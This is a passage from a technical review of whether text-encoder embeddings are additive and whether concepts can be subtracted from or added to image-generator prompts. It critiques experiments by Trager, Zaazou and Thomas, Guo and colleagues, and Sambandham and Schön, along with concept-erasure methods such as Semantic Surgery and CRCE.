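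| | MIT-States: attribute | MIT-States: object | MIT-States: both | UT Zappos: attribute | UT Zappos: object | UT Zappos: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full captions | 16.2% | 47.8% | 7.7% | 17.1% | 55.7% | 12.4% |
| Words encoded separately | 19.3% | 49.3% | 10.0% | 10.3% | 51.0% | 8.4% |
| Ideal words | 21.4% | 50.8% | 11.5% | 19.2% | 55.3% | 10.8% |

Replacing the real embeddings with sums lowered accuracy only slightly on shoes and improved it on MIT-States. This is good evidence of additive structure, but classification is an easy test to pass because the right label only has to rank first. Trager and colleagues prove that the additive approximation gives the same answer as the full captions whenever an image's best attribute doesn't depend on the object and its best object doesn't depend on the attribute. This condition can hold even when the embeddings are noticeably non-additive.

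The results also show that the embeddings are not exactly additive. If they were, full captions and sums of ideal words would give identical predictions. On MIT-States, the share of images with both labels right is almost four percentage points higher with the sums, probably because averaging over many objects cancels out quirks of individual captions.

Words encoded separately gave weaker results than averages over many contexts. For shoe attributes, the separately encoded words were right 10.3% of the time and the averages 19.2%. An average seems to capture what a word contributes to a phrase better than the word encoded by itself. This may be a problem for Semantic Surgery, which computes its direction from the concept's name alone.

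An ideal word also has a different reference point from a concept direction. The ideal words for a set of colours sum to zero, so u(green) represents green relative to the other colours in the set. Subtracting it from a phrase leaves an average colour rather than no colour. Trager and colleagues found this structure when replacing one part with another of the same kind. Their experiments don't test whether the vectors are equally regular for removing a part without replacing it, such as removing a dog from a beach.

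There is also a theoretical reason to expect additive structure, at least in image encoders. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) considers linear classifiers that learn from some combinations of concepts and must recognise all the others. If the classifiers always succeed, and give the same probabilities whichever permitted combinations they learned from, then under standard training each embedding must be a sum of one part per concept, with the directions of different concepts at right angles. Subtracting one concept would then leave the others unchanged. No real model fully meets these conditions, but Uselis and colleagues found partial additivity and directions nearly at right angles in CLIP and two other families of image encoders. Encoders with more of this structure did better on unseen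 combinations.

#### Comparing a joint prompt with the sum of its parts

Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, measured additivity in text encoders more directly. They used 5,000 object-background pairs, such as "bird" and "swamp". For each pair, they encoded "a photo of a bird", "a photo of a swamp" and "a photo of a bird, swamp", and scaled each vector to length 1. The score is the cosine between the joint prompt's vector and the sum of the other two. For word2vec and the language model BERT, they used the bare words instead. SigLIP 2 is a newer model that learns from images and captions in much the same way as CLIP.

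The last column below, which is not in their paper, gives the score an encoder would get if it ignored one of the two words, so that the joint vector equalled the other word's vector. That score is √((1 + c)/2), where c is the cosine between the two single-word vectors.

| Encoder | Cosine between the two words | Joint vector and sum | If one word were ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
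| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-W | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| BERT | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

Zaazou and Thomas conclude that CLIP and SigLIP 2 are nearly as additive as word2vec and much more additive than BERT. The comparison with BERT is fairly convincing because BERT and CLIP ViT-L/14 have almost the same cosine similarity between single words, so their results can be compared directly, and CLIP comes closer to the sum of the single-word embeddings.

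The comparison with word2vec is much less informative. Word2vec has no vector for a phrase, so people usually represent one by adding or averaging the vectors of its words. If Zaazou and Thomas did this, a score near 1 was guaranteed. CLIP's scores are about what an encoder would get by ignoring half the prompt. Only the smaller SigLIP 2 model does better than that, and by less than 0.01.

CLIP's scores look high mainly because its text embeddings have a lot in common. *Hide and Seek* (2026) models a CLIP text vector as a centre that all texts share plus an offset for the concept. Suppose this centre accounts for the whole cosine of 0.65 between single words in ViT-L/14, and the offsets are at right angles to each other. An encoder whose offsets add perfectly would then score 0.95. It would fall short of 1 because the sum of the two single-word vectors contains the centre twice, while the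 joint vector contains it once. An encoder that ignored one word would still score 0.91, and one that ignored both would score 0.89. These scores span only 0.06, and the measured score of 0.87 is below all of them.

This doesn't mean that CLIP ignores the words. The joint prompts have a comma and no second article, and this odd form may add content found in neither single prompt. But the test can't distinguish an additive encoder from a non-additive one. A better version would subtract the shared part first. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) does something similar for vision models. It measures the effect of each word relative to an input with neither word intact, then subtracts the two separate effects from the effect of the pair. For a CLIP model, the remainder was not significantly closer to or further from the target meaning after correction for multiple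 tests. The paper notes that this doesn't prove that the effect of the pair equals the sum of the separate effects.

Zaazou and Thomas ran the same test on 300,000 images made by pasting an object onto a background. CLIP scored 0.79 to 0.82 and SigLIP 2 scored 0.90 to 0.91, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for image encoders trained on category labels. These scores have the same weakness, and Zaazou and Thomas don't report the cosines between separate objects and backgrounds, which readers would need to judge how much to discount the scores.

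Adding the vectors of whole object descriptions works poorly in at least one case. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) searched for pictures of simple scenes with several objects, using phrases such as "large red rubber sphere". The vector for a single object was very good at finding pictures with the right attributes. With the average of all the object vectors in a scene, the share of correct pictures found in the top ten was 0.094, compared with 0.230 for the ordinary CLIP baseline. This suggests that sums become less reliable when each part has its own attributes, but it is not a pure test of additivity, because averaging also makes each object's offset smaller relative to the shared centre.

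### Sums of parts in language-model embeddings

The most careful test of additivity comes from outside image generation. In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) used 2,458 sentences from a collection of conversations with digital assistants. Each sentence has labels for three or four of 47 concepts, and the sentences contain 90 combinations of concepts. For example, a request for an adventure film at a particular cinema in Newark has the labels "location", "theater name" and "genre".

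Guo and colleagues encoded the sentences with SBERT (a small sentence-embedding model), an OpenAI embedding model, and Llama 2 (an open language model from Meta). All three give one vector per sentence, which corresponds to a pooled embedding rather than the token sequence that Stable Diffusion reads.

The first of the tests' two stages, canonical correlation analysis, finds a weighted sum of the 47 labels and a weighted sum of the embedding's entries that correlate as strongly as possible across the sentences. It then finds further pairs of sums that capture what the earlier ones missed. With hundreds of entries to weight, the analysis finds some correlation even in random data, so Guo and colleagues repeated it 100 times with the labels shuffled among the sentences. For SBERT's and OpenAI's embeddings, the correlations were significantly higher with the real labels than with the shuffled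 ones. The researchers skipped this stage for Llama because its embeddings have too many dimensions.

This shows that a linear formula can read concepts from the embedding, which is closer to separability than to additivity. The other stage tests whether the concepts add:

1. Average the embeddings of all sentences with the same combination of concepts, which gives 90 vectors.
2. Set one of the 90 aside and find one vector per concept so that the sums best match the other 89.
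3. Add up the vectors for the concepts in the missing combination, and compare the result with the real average.

This extends the old word analogies. Suppose the known combinations are "location and genre", "location and date" and "theater name and genre". The prediction for "theater name and date" is then

(theater name and genre) + (location and date) − (location and genre).

If concepts contribute the same vector in every combination, the prediction is exact. Guo and colleagues measured how often the real average was among the five vectors closest to the prediction. They did the same for predictions made with shuffled labels, to see how often a prediction could succeed without any such structure.

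| Embeddings | Cosine, real labels | Cosine, shuffled labels | In top five, real labels | In top five, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.776 | 0.487 | 59% | 4% |
| OpenAI | 0.775 | 0.494 | 57% | 4% |
| Llama 2 | 0.936 | 0.815 | 52% | 5% |

All the differences between real and shuffled labels are statistically significant. For these sentences, the embeddings of known combinations help predict new ones.

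Llama has the highest cosine, but it is the weaker evidence. Predictions from meaningless labels already reach 0.815, because Llama's sentence vectors all point in similar directions and any average of them resembles any other. The real labels add only 0.12 to that, compared with 0.29 for SBERT. Llama also does worst at picking out the right combination. (The ranking does depend on the measure. Of the gap between the shuffled score and a perfect 1, the real labels close 65% for Llama and 56% for SBERT.)

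A raw cosine can be misleading. Before any training, BERT scored 0.9884 with real labels and 0.9882 with shuffled ones, because its vectors were so similar that every prediction was nearly perfect regardless of the labels. After two million training steps, the scores were 0.954 and 0.909. Without the shuffled baseline, training would seem to have made the embeddings less additive.

Guo and colleagues report that additivity peaks in SBERT's middle layers and drops in the last one, where the cosine falls from 0.94 to 0.78. The baseline complicates this conclusion, because the score with shuffled labels falls further, from 0.83 to 0.49, so the advantage of the real labels grows. Top-five retrieval barely changes, from 62% to 59%. The last layer seems to spread the sentences further apart, which lowers the cosine of any imperfect prediction.

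Retrieval is harder to inflate in this way, and its results are modest. The right vector was among the five closest to the prediction for only 52% to 59% of combinations, though random guessing would achieve this only about 6% of the time. Even untrained BERT scored 44%, the same as after a million training steps. Sentences with the same labels probably share many words, and an untrained network's output still carries some information about the words it received. Part of the success in retrieval may therefore come from shared vocabulary rather than additive structure that the model learned.

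Two features of the design make the task easier than removing a concept from a prompt. First, each combination has about 27 sentences on average, and averaging them cancels much of the variation in wording, whereas subtraction has to work on a single prompt. Second, the labels are broad categories, so "location" covers Newark and every other place in the data. Guo and colleagues note that incomplete labels can also cause errors, for instance when a theatre's name reveals its location. Their residuals therefore include errors from labelling as well as failures of additivity.

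Guo and colleagues also tested word2vec by predicting a word's vector from its root and suffixes, for example by adding the vectors for "weight", "y" and "ly" to predict "weightily". The cosine between predicted and real vectors was 0.44, higher than in every shuffled run but far below the 0.99 that Zaazou and Thomas report. The tasks differ, since Zaazou and Thomas combined whole words, but the gap still shows how much a score can depend on whether the test predicts a vector that the model learned separately or one that is a sum by construction.

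### Subtraction judged by retrieval

In *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, Baia and Cavallaro (2025) tried subtracting a part rather than adding parts to predict a whole. To explain why a classifier marks some photographs as private, they removed one element at a time from the photograph's embedding and checked whether the decision changed. They used OmniBind rather than CLIP to place text and images in a common space.

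They began with an additivity test much like that of Zaazou and Thomas. Across 1,000 random pairs of concepts, the cosine between the embedding of the joint text and the sum of the separate embeddings averaged 0.61. For three concepts, it averaged 0.53. They compare these figures with the average cosine between synonyms of "car", which is only 0.35, and conclude that the embeddings are linearly compositional.

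The low figure for synonyms rules out the explanation that all OmniBind vectors are alike, but it is the wrong baseline for a sum, because a sum always resembles its parts. Two vectors of equal length at right angles each have a cosine of 0.71 with their sum, and three such vectors each have a cosine of 0.58. The joint text was therefore less similar to the sum than a single concept would be, unless the separate embeddings tend to point in opposite directions. The sum captures something about the joint text, but much of the joint vector points in other directions.

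To test subtraction, the researchers subtracted a concept's embedding from a caption's embedding and searched for the closest images. Subtracting "a woman" from "a woman in a green field" returned pictures of empty fields. Subtracting "car" from "a red car" returned a red object that was not a car. They also subtracted concepts from the embeddings of photographs. Subtracting "baby" lowered the similarity to "baby" and "one year old", while similarity to unrelated concepts stayed about the same.

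Subtraction should produce these results, and they include a rough check of locality. But Baia and Cavallaro present them only as examples and give no success rate over a larger set. Retrieval is also a lenient test, because a search always returns the closest picture in the collection, even when the vector is far from all of them. An image generator uses the vector itself. In *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), averaging two CLIP image embeddings produced a picture that combined both images, but subtracting part of an image moved the embedding outside the region covered in training and produced strange pictures.

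Trager and colleagues report scores, but for replacing a concept rather than removing it. Their task was to find pictures of a particular shirt from a description such as "a person wearing a shirt sitting on a couch" and five photographs of the shirt. They took the text embedding, subtracted the average image embedding of shirts in general, and added the average for that shirt. This scored 37.0 on a scale where 100 means the right picture always comes first. A method that trains a new token for each item scored 28.4. Leaving out the subtraction lowered the score from 37.0 to 22.1.

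The subtraction clearly matters here, but it has two effects that the experiment doesn't separate. It removes the generic shirt, and it cancels whatever all CLIP image embeddings have in common, which would otherwise distort the text query. The experiment also adds a replacement for everything it subtracts, so the result is more likely to stay near real embeddings than it would be after subtraction alone.

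*Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested whether one word could be replaced with another in CLIP's embeddings of pictures of colour words printed in conflicting colours. The researchers subtracted one word's average vector from the image embedding and added another's. They counted an edit as successful if the result was closer to a prompt for the new word than to a prompt for the old one, and every edit succeeded. However, an embedding can pass that test while being far from both prompts. Success also doesn't show that the subtraction removed the old word, because the edit adds the new word's vector.

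Trager and colleagues also removed unwanted content by averaging. The Waterbirds dataset tests whether a classifier can tell land birds from water birds regardless of the background. They encoded each kind of bird with several backgrounds and averaged the results, so that the resulting label favoured no background. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 45.3% to 64.6%. A method that projects the backgrounds out reached 61.4%, or 68.8% with an extra calibration step. In a similar test that removed gender from hair-colour labels, averaging reached 83.9% and the two projection methods 71.1% and 76.1%. Linear edits can therefore reduce an unwanted concept's effect on classification. But the classifier only has to choose between two labels, and it can choose correctly even when much of the background remains.

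### The missing direct test

None of these experiments measures how close the result of subtraction comes to the embedding of the same prompt written without the concept. Xiong and colleagues didn't measure this either. Nobody seems to have published this comparison for an image generator's prompt embeddings, although a researcher could easily write the concept-free prompts by hand.

Let p be a prompt with the concept, p′ the same prompt rewritten without it, φ the text encoder and v the concept direction. A suitable measure is

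r = |φ(p) − v − φ(p′)| / |φ(p) − φ(p′)|.

The numerator of r is the distance to the right answer after subtraction, and the denominator is the distance before it. A value of 0 means subtraction is perfect, 1 means it is no better than doing nothing, and anything above 1 means it makes the result worse. Measuring r across a few thousand prompts would show how common the good and bad results in the earlier table are.

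The division matters because a raw cosine or distance would be hard to interpret. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) changed captions slightly and compared CLIP's end-token vectors before and after. The cosine was 0.943 when the colours changed and 0.992 when the relation between objects changed. A subtracted embedding with a cosine of 0.94 to the dog-free prompt might therefore be as wrong as a caption with the wrong colours.

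These small differences still contain usable information. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) applied a learned linear map to CLIP's text vectors, after which captions were easier to tell apart from scrambled versions of themselves. So an error that looks negligible by cosine similarity could change a prompt's meaning.

A small distance does not always mean a small change in meaning, either. According to *CRCE* (2025), "dog" is 0.419 from "cat" in CLIP's space but 0.539 from "guide dog". An error of about 0.5 in the subtracted embedding might therefore add a harmless detail or turn one animal into another. The test should include controls, such as subtracting the direction of an unrelated concept and measuring r again. If subtracting "teapot" brought the dog prompts almost as close to their targets as subtracting "dog" did, most of the improvement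 would come from something other than removing the concept of a dog.

The position mismatch that complicates subtraction would also affect this test. Rewriting "a dog on a beach" as "a beach" moves "beach" from the fifth position to the second, so part of the measured error would come from this shift rather than from a failure to remove the dog. Reporting r separately for the words, the end token and the padding would show how much this matters.

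A prompt can also have several acceptable versions without the concept. "A man walking his dog" could become "a man walking" or "a man outdoors". We can consider the edit as good as a careful rewrite if the embedding after subtraction is about as close to one of these versions as they are to each other.

Even a good result on these tests would not show how the generator responds. *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding* (2026) studied a different task, in which a system locates an object in a picture from a prompt describing it. Across 15 pairs of prompts, the similarity of their CLIP embeddings explained only 34% of the variation in how much the system's answers disagreed. Some prompts with similar embeddings led the system to different parts of the picture.

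## How far a direction can be pushed, and what else it changes

Comparing embeddings shows roughly where an edit moves a prompt's embedding, but not how the images change as the edit gets stronger. Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Embedding Arithmetic*, moved embeddings along concept directions by increasing amounts and examined the resulting images. They wanted to counter stereotypes, such as a generator that draws every nurse as a woman. Their method adds directions for gender and race instead of subtracting them, but like some removal methods, it computes each direction as an average difference between prompts with and without a concept.

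### Steering portraits by gender and race

To compute the direction for "female", Sambandham and Schön encode prompts for ten professions, such as doctor, teacher and mechanic, with and without the word, and average the ten differences. They do the same for "male", for four racial categories and for the eight combinations of gender and race, which gives 14 directions. For each image, they add one direction, multiplied by a strength α, to the pooled CLIP embedding. The two generators, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5-Large, also use token vectors from T5, which the method leaves unchanged.

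They tested four hypotheses:

1. The directions for different attributes are at right angles.
2. The direction for a combination, such as "black female", equals the sum of the directions for its parts.
3. Within a limited range, a stronger push has a predictable effect.
4. Directions computed from some professions also work for others.

The directions were not at right angles to each other. "Male" and "female" even had a positive cosine, and the directions for race were also correlated with each other. Sambandham and Schön conclude that the space is entangled and suggest that "male" and "female" share something like "human subject".

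This is weaker evidence of entanglement than it seems, because "male" and "female" are two values of the same attribute. Uselis and colleagues' theory predicts right angles between the directions for different attributes, such as gender and hair colour, but not between those for two values of one attribute. Both directions also start from the same prompt without a gender, so both include the change that adding any adjective makes to the embedding.

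The overlap still matters for subtraction. If the two directions have equal length, we can write "male" as s + m and "female" as s − m, where s is the shared part and m, at right angles to it, is the difference in gender. Their cosine is then

(|s|² − |m|²) / (|s|² + |m|²),

which is positive whenever the shared part is the longer one. At a cosine of 0.5, the shared part would make up three quarters of each direction's squared length. Adding "female" changes the embedding by s − m, while subtracting "male" changes it by −s − m. Both edits move away from "male" along m, but they move in opposite directions along s, so subtracting one gender is not the same as adding the other.

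For gender, subtracting one direction from the other cancels the part they share. The concept "dog" has no opposite, so the shared part has to be estimated from other concepts, much as CARE does with its anchors.

Sums of directions did better. Each sum of a race and a gender direction had a cosine above 0.87 with the direction measured for the combination. But this figure needs a baseline. If the race and gender directions had a cosine of 0.5 with each other, their sum would also have a cosine of about 0.87 with a combined direction that matched only one of them. Even without that concern, a cosine of 0.87 between vectors of equal length means an error about half as long as the vectors.

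The images are better evidence. Sambandham and Schön generated 100 images for each condition, and for most combinations the summed and measured directions produced the intended group at rates within 3% of each other. The main exception was "Indian female", which they attribute to scarce training data or errors by the automatic classifier. Adding an attribute apparently works even with a fairly large error in the direction.

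### How strong a push the pictures tolerate

For the third hypothesis, Sambandham and Schön used two professions outside the original ten. They pushed "carpenter" towards "female" and "nurse" towards "male", at strengths from 0 to 5. The classifier's confidence in the new gender rose steadily in both cases. Carpenters became women at a strength of about 0.75, while nurses became men only at about 1.5.

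A coherence score measures how well the image still shows the profession. It is the average probability of "yes" from three visual question-answering models when asked whether the person is, for example, a nurse. The score stayed stable while the gender changed, then fell sharply above a strength of about 3. At a strength of 4, the example images clearly no longer showed the profession.

Sambandham and Schön call this local linearity, but a steady rise shows only that more of the direction produces more of the attribute, not that equal steps have equal effects. The two turning points suggest that the required strength depends on the prompt, probably because the generator associates nurses with women more strongly than carpenters with men. Likewise, a subtraction of fixed length may be enough to remove a weakly implied concept but too little to remove a strongly implied one.

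The meaning of a strength of 1 is also unclear. *Embedding Arithmetic* scales directions to length 1 for its analysis, while a later paper by the same researchers defines strength as a multiple of the raw average difference. Under the later definition, a strength of 1 reproduces the word's average effect, and pictures stay coherent up to a strength of about 3. That limit may not apply to Semantic Surgery. It subtracts at most one full concept direction, but its directions are measured from the empty prompt and are probably longer than the effect of one adjective.

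### Using the directions on other professions

To test whether the directions transfer, Sambandham and Schön applied them at a strength of 1.25 to four professions with strong gender stereotypes. They made 100 images of each and measured diversity by entropy, which is 0 if everyone belongs to one group and 1 if the groups are equally common. The table gives the scores before and after adding the combined race and gender directions:

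| | FLUX.1-dev: gender | FLUX.1-dev: race | FLUX.1-dev: coherence | SD 3.5-Large: gender | SD 3.5-Large: race | SD 3.5-Large: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 0.50 → 0.99 | 0.17 → 0.82 | 0.58 → 0.61 | 0.10 → 0.99 | 0.47 → 0.91 | 0.61 → 0.62 |
| Mechanic | 0.08 → 0.99 | 0.08 → 0.93 | 0.64 → 0.60 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.14 → 0.96 | 0.69 → 0.61 |
| Flight attendant | 0.41 → 0.99 | 0.18 → 0.79 | 0.62 → 0.62 | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.38 → 0.94 | 0.67 → 0.66 |
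| Nurse | 0.00 → 0.68 | 0.21 → 0.80 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.00 → 0.85 | 0.16 → 0.98 | 0.62 → 0.61 |

These are large gains in diversity, mostly with little loss of coherence. Mechanics are not a fair test of transfer because "mechanic" is one of the ten professions used to compute the directions. The other three professions support the hypothesis, though not equally well. Stable Diffusion 3.5's entropy of 0.53 for flight attendants means that it still drew about 88% of them as one gender.

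In a check using the profession "carpenter", real photographs and generated portraits had median coherence scores above 0.45, while unrelated images scored below 0.25. But the score covers only the profession, so it would miss a changed background or pose.

Adding only a gender direction sometimes also changed race. Racial entropy fell from 0.47 to 0.36 among firefighters in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and rose from 0.08 to 0.22 among mechanics in FLUX. Some of this may be chance, given only 100 images per profession, but entanglement would produce this kind of side effect.

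Averaging the direction over ten professions was important. When Sambandham and Schön computed the direction from "mechanic" alone, 96% of carpenters were still men. With a direction from "childcare worker" alone, 85% of flight attendants kept the stereotyped gender. A likely reason is that "mechanic" already implies a man, so adding a gender to it has an unusual effect. Balanced sets of two or four professions were enough to even out the genders, but ten preserved the profession more consistently.

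Like the results of Trager and colleagues, this suggests that Semantic Surgery should average its direction over many contexts instead of using the concept's name alone. This would require encoding more prompts in advance.

### What adding a direction tells us about subtracting it

In the embedding space, adding a concept's estimated direction is as accurate as subtracting it. Let d be the actual difference between the embeddings of a prompt with the concept and the same prompt without it, and let v be the estimated direction. Adding v to the embedding without the concept gives an error of v − d. Subtracting v from the embedding with the concept gives an error of d − v, which has the same length, so measuring one error would also give the other.

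Sambandham and Schön measured images instead, where the two tasks differ. To turn a carpenter into a woman, the edit only has to add enough of the attribute for the generator to draw it, but to remove a dog, it has to cancel almost everything that could produce one. A direction that captures only part of the concept might therefore be enough to change the carpenter but not to remove the dog.

The edit also leaves the T5 vectors unchanged. The T5 vectors for "a carpenter" don't specify a gender, so they don't conflict with the edited CLIP embedding. But if a user asks for a dog, subtracting its direction from the CLIP embedding leaves the dog in the T5 vectors. The success of these directions in FLUX is therefore good evidence that editing CLIP's pooled embedding can steer an unspecified attribute, but weak evidence that it can remove something the prompt names.

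A single direction also affects everyone in the picture. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (Sambandham and Schön, 2026) tested this on prompts for groups of two to four people, with 4,500 images per method and generator. Adding one direction to the whole prompt made FLUX's racial balance across all images nearly even, but people within the same image became more alike. Entropy within an image fell from 0.52 to 0.29, with a similar fall in Stable Diffusion 3.5.

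They solve this by finding each person in the half-finished picture and applying a separate direction inside that person's outline. This raised the entropy within FLUX's images to 0.79, but generating a picture of three people took 14.6 seconds instead of 7.8.

Subtraction has the same limitation when a concept occurs more than once. For "a woman in a red coat beside a red car", a user might want to remove the red only from the car. Semantic Surgery subtracts nearly the same vector from most positions in the prompt, so it cannot target the car without also affecting the coat.

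### Which meanings a direction covers

A company that bans dogs presumably also wants to ban guide dogs and poodles, but not cats. If similar meanings had nearby embeddings, the company could remove everything within some distance of "dog". *CRCE* gives distances in CLIP's space that show why this fails:

| | Distance from "dog" |
|---|---|
| "cat" | 0.419 |
| "pig" | 0.466 |
| "service dog" | 0.533 |
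| "guide dog" | 0.539 |

Any sphere around "dog" that includes guide dogs also includes cats and pigs.

The same problem can affect directions. Suppose that "dog" and another concept are both at distance h from the empty prompt and at distance r from each other. The cosine between their concept directions is then

1 − r² / (2h²).

A smaller r gives a higher cosine, so "cat" would be closer in direction to "dog" than "guide dog" is. A threshold low enough to catch guide dogs would also catch cats.

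The comparison isn't quite fair to CLIP, however, because "guide dog" and "service dog" each have one more word than "cat" and "pig". Some of the distance may come from adding a word, like the shared part of the "male" and "female" directions. Single words such as "poodle" would make a better test.

The image results are also more encouraging than these distances. When Xiong and colleagues removed dogs, a detector found no dogs in images generated from paraphrased prompts. In images of the other nine kinds of object, including cats, it still recognised the object 86.4% of the time, compared with 86.7% without the edit. The full prompts apparently separated dogs from cats better than the distances between short names suggest. Those tests don't show whether the method could also remove guide dogs while preserving cats.

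*CRCE* uses two lists written by a language model instead of distances. One list has terms to erase along with the target, and the other has similar concepts to keep. The terms to erase include synonyms, narrower terms and descriptions, such as "The 45th President of the United States" for Donald Trump. Each term gets a certainty between 0.2 and 1. The method then retrains the generator to avoid the terms on the first list and leave its output for the second unchanged, giving more weight to terms with higher certainty.

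For everyday objects, this reduced recognition of the target from 83.3% to 1.3%, while a variant based on a sphere left it at 26.7%. For related terms not seen in training, the target was still recognised in 26.3% of images with the lists and 62.4% with the sphere, so the lists clearly describe the concept better. The sphere preserved unseen neighbouring concepts slightly better, at 84.8% compared with 79.6% for the lists.

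Subtraction could use the same lists without retraining. A language model could write the terms to remove, and the text encoder could compute a direction or a subspace from them. The terms to keep could help set the detection threshold. Words with several meanings would still be a problem. The *CRCE* dataset lists "bat (animal)" and "bat (sports equipment)" separately, but a direction computed from "bat" alone probably mixes the two. Subtracting it from a prompt about cricket could leave some of the sports equipment and give the embedding a negative animal component.

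### Phrases whose meanings do not add

Adding the embeddings of a phrase's words approximates the phrase's embedding best when the phrase has a literal meaning. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) measured how similar several embeddings were to that of "red ball" in models from Google and Mistral. The sum of "red" and "ball" was almost as similar as "red-colored ball", and more similar than either word alone. The comparison with single words makes this better evidence than a high cosine similarity alone.

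*Semantic Representation and Inference for NLP* (2021) contrasts "hot dog" with "brown dog", which means a dog that is brown. *On the Compositionality Prediction of Noun Phrases using Poincaré Embeddings* (2019) points out that a hot dog shares no category with "hot" or "dog" except very abstract ones such as "physical entity".

In the notation of Trager and colleagues, we can write the embedding of the phrase as

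u(hot dog) = u₀ + u(hot) + u(dog) + r,

where r is whatever the sum of the parts fails to explain. For "brown dog", r should be small. For "hot dog", r has to supply the sausage and cancel most of the animal. If the encoder does this well, the embedding has no animal left to remove, and subtracting u(dog) leaves a sausage and a negative dog. If it does this badly, the subtraction may help to keep an animal out of the picture. The outcome depends on how well CLIP understands the idiom, and the formula doesn't settle that.

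When the concept to remove is "dog", the presence score ideally shouldn't trigger a change to "a hot dog with mustard". The separability test of Xiong and colleagues doesn't show whether it would, because the test had no prompts that use a concept's name in another sense, such as "the chair of a committee" for the concept "chair". A detector that reacts to the word in any sense could pass this test and still damage harmless requests.

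Many phrases fall between these extremes. In "spelling bee", an example from *Geometry of Compositionality* (2016), "spelling" has its usual meaning and "bee" doesn't. Removing spelling from a picture of a spelling bee therefore makes some sense, but removing the insect does not. One dataset in that paper rates 90 noun compounds from 0 to 5 for how literally they use their words. Guo and colleagues also list phrasal verbs such as "take off" and sarcastic remarks such as "yeah right" among phrases whose meaning differs from the combined meanings of their words.

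A "bad apple" can be a rotten fruit or a person who causes trouble, and only the context shows which is meant. For *SemEval-2025 Task 1* (2025), a competition on idioms in text and images, annotators created scenes for both meanings, and human experts supervised the image generator to make sure that each picture matched the intended one. If the target is "apple", a removal method should edit the prompt only when the phrase means the fruit.

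Similes name something that the picture usually shouldn't contain. In "a soldier as brave as a lion", the user wants the bravery but probably no lion. *Simile Understanding in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) examines how often generators draw such comparisons literally. Subtracting "lion" could weaken the soldier's bravery along with the animal, because the word also conveys how brave the soldier is.

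Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not work for abstract or metaphorical concepts such as "a feeling of nostalgia", for which a clean vector may not exist. To remove a dog, we can write the same prompt without the dog and use its embedding as the target. A faded photograph of a childhood street may be nostalgic because of the fading, the street and the viewer's own memories, and removing the nostalgia could mean changing any of them. No single prompt is then the right target, so we would not know what to subtract even if the encoder were perfectly additive. It is also hard to check whether an abstract concept has been removed, because there is often no reliable image detector for it.

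### Leaving the region of ordinary prompts

Even a direction that represents a concept well can be subtracted too far. Subtracting more of the "dog" direction than an embedding contains leaves a negative amount, which no real caption has. The generator learned from embeddings of real captions, so its training doesn't determine what it should draw from such an embedding.

*Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* suggests this is why subtracting one image embedding from another produced a strange picture. However, that subtraction also cancels the baseline the two embeddings share, which Semantic Surgery preserves.

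Another test in the same thesis added the embeddings of "An image of a man" and "An image of a queen" and subtracted that of "An image of a woman". Two additions and one subtraction leave the baseline in place, and the result was much better. The 16 pictures from this combination looked no different from 16 made with "An image of a king", and both sets showed men in suits. However, a trained network converted the text embeddings before generation and may have corrected some of the error.

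An edit that preserves the baseline can still produce an unnatural embedding. If Semantic Surgery wrongly detects a dog in the worked example's "a beach", the subtraction makes the embedding about 40% longer and its dog coordinate strongly negative. Projection at right angles never makes an embedding longer, so it avoids this overshoot, but it sets the dog coordinate to zero, which isn't always natural either.

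Semantic Surgery limits the risk through the presence score, which never exceeds 1. Xiong and colleagues also derive a limit on the strength, as part of their argument for the optional step that inspects the image. Let R be the probability that the unwanted concept appears, v the direction to subtract, and g the length of R's gradient at the prompt embedding. Let η measure how well v lines up with that gradient, and let L limit how fast the gradient can change. Then

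R after the edit ≤ R before the edit − ρηg|v| + Lρ²|v|²/2.

The middle term is the expected benefit, which grows in proportion to the strength ρ. The last term allows for the gradient turning along the way and grows with the square of ρ. The formula therefore guarantees an improvement only if

ρ < 2ηg / (L|v|),

and the guaranteed improvement is greatest at half that strength. This is a good argument against pushing without limit, but it doesn't say where to stop, because Xiong and colleagues don't measure η or L. It also concerns only the unwanted concept, so a low R doesn't show that the embedding is still in a region the generator can handle.

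Other methods try more directly to stay near real embeddings. SAFREE projects its edited tokens back towards the original prompt, and MANCE limits each step by the distance to neighbouring examples. Either idea could be combined with subtraction, for instance by reducing ρ until the edited embedding is about as close to real prompt embeddings as those are to each other.

Sambandham and Schön's work on groups provides some evidence of what happens without such a limit. They varied the strength from 1.5 to 3.5 in FLUX. The share of people who matched the intended race rose from 57% to 72% at a strength of 2.5, then fell to 44% at 3.5, so too strong a push weakened even the attribute it was supposed to add. Image quality and the match with the prompt also dropped sharply at 3.5. These strengths aren't comparable with those for single portraits, because the method amplifies the effect within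 each person's outline and applies it only during some of the denoising steps.

Good image quality is not enough to show that an edit has worked. Adding one direction to the whole prompt in FLUX raised an automatic measure of visual appeal by 0.34, but lowered the similarity between image and prompt from 0.32 to 0.24. The edited embeddings apparently still produced attractive pictures, but ones that fitted the user's request less well. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, appeal also rose, but the similarity hardly changed.

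## Whether removing a concept from the text removes it from the image

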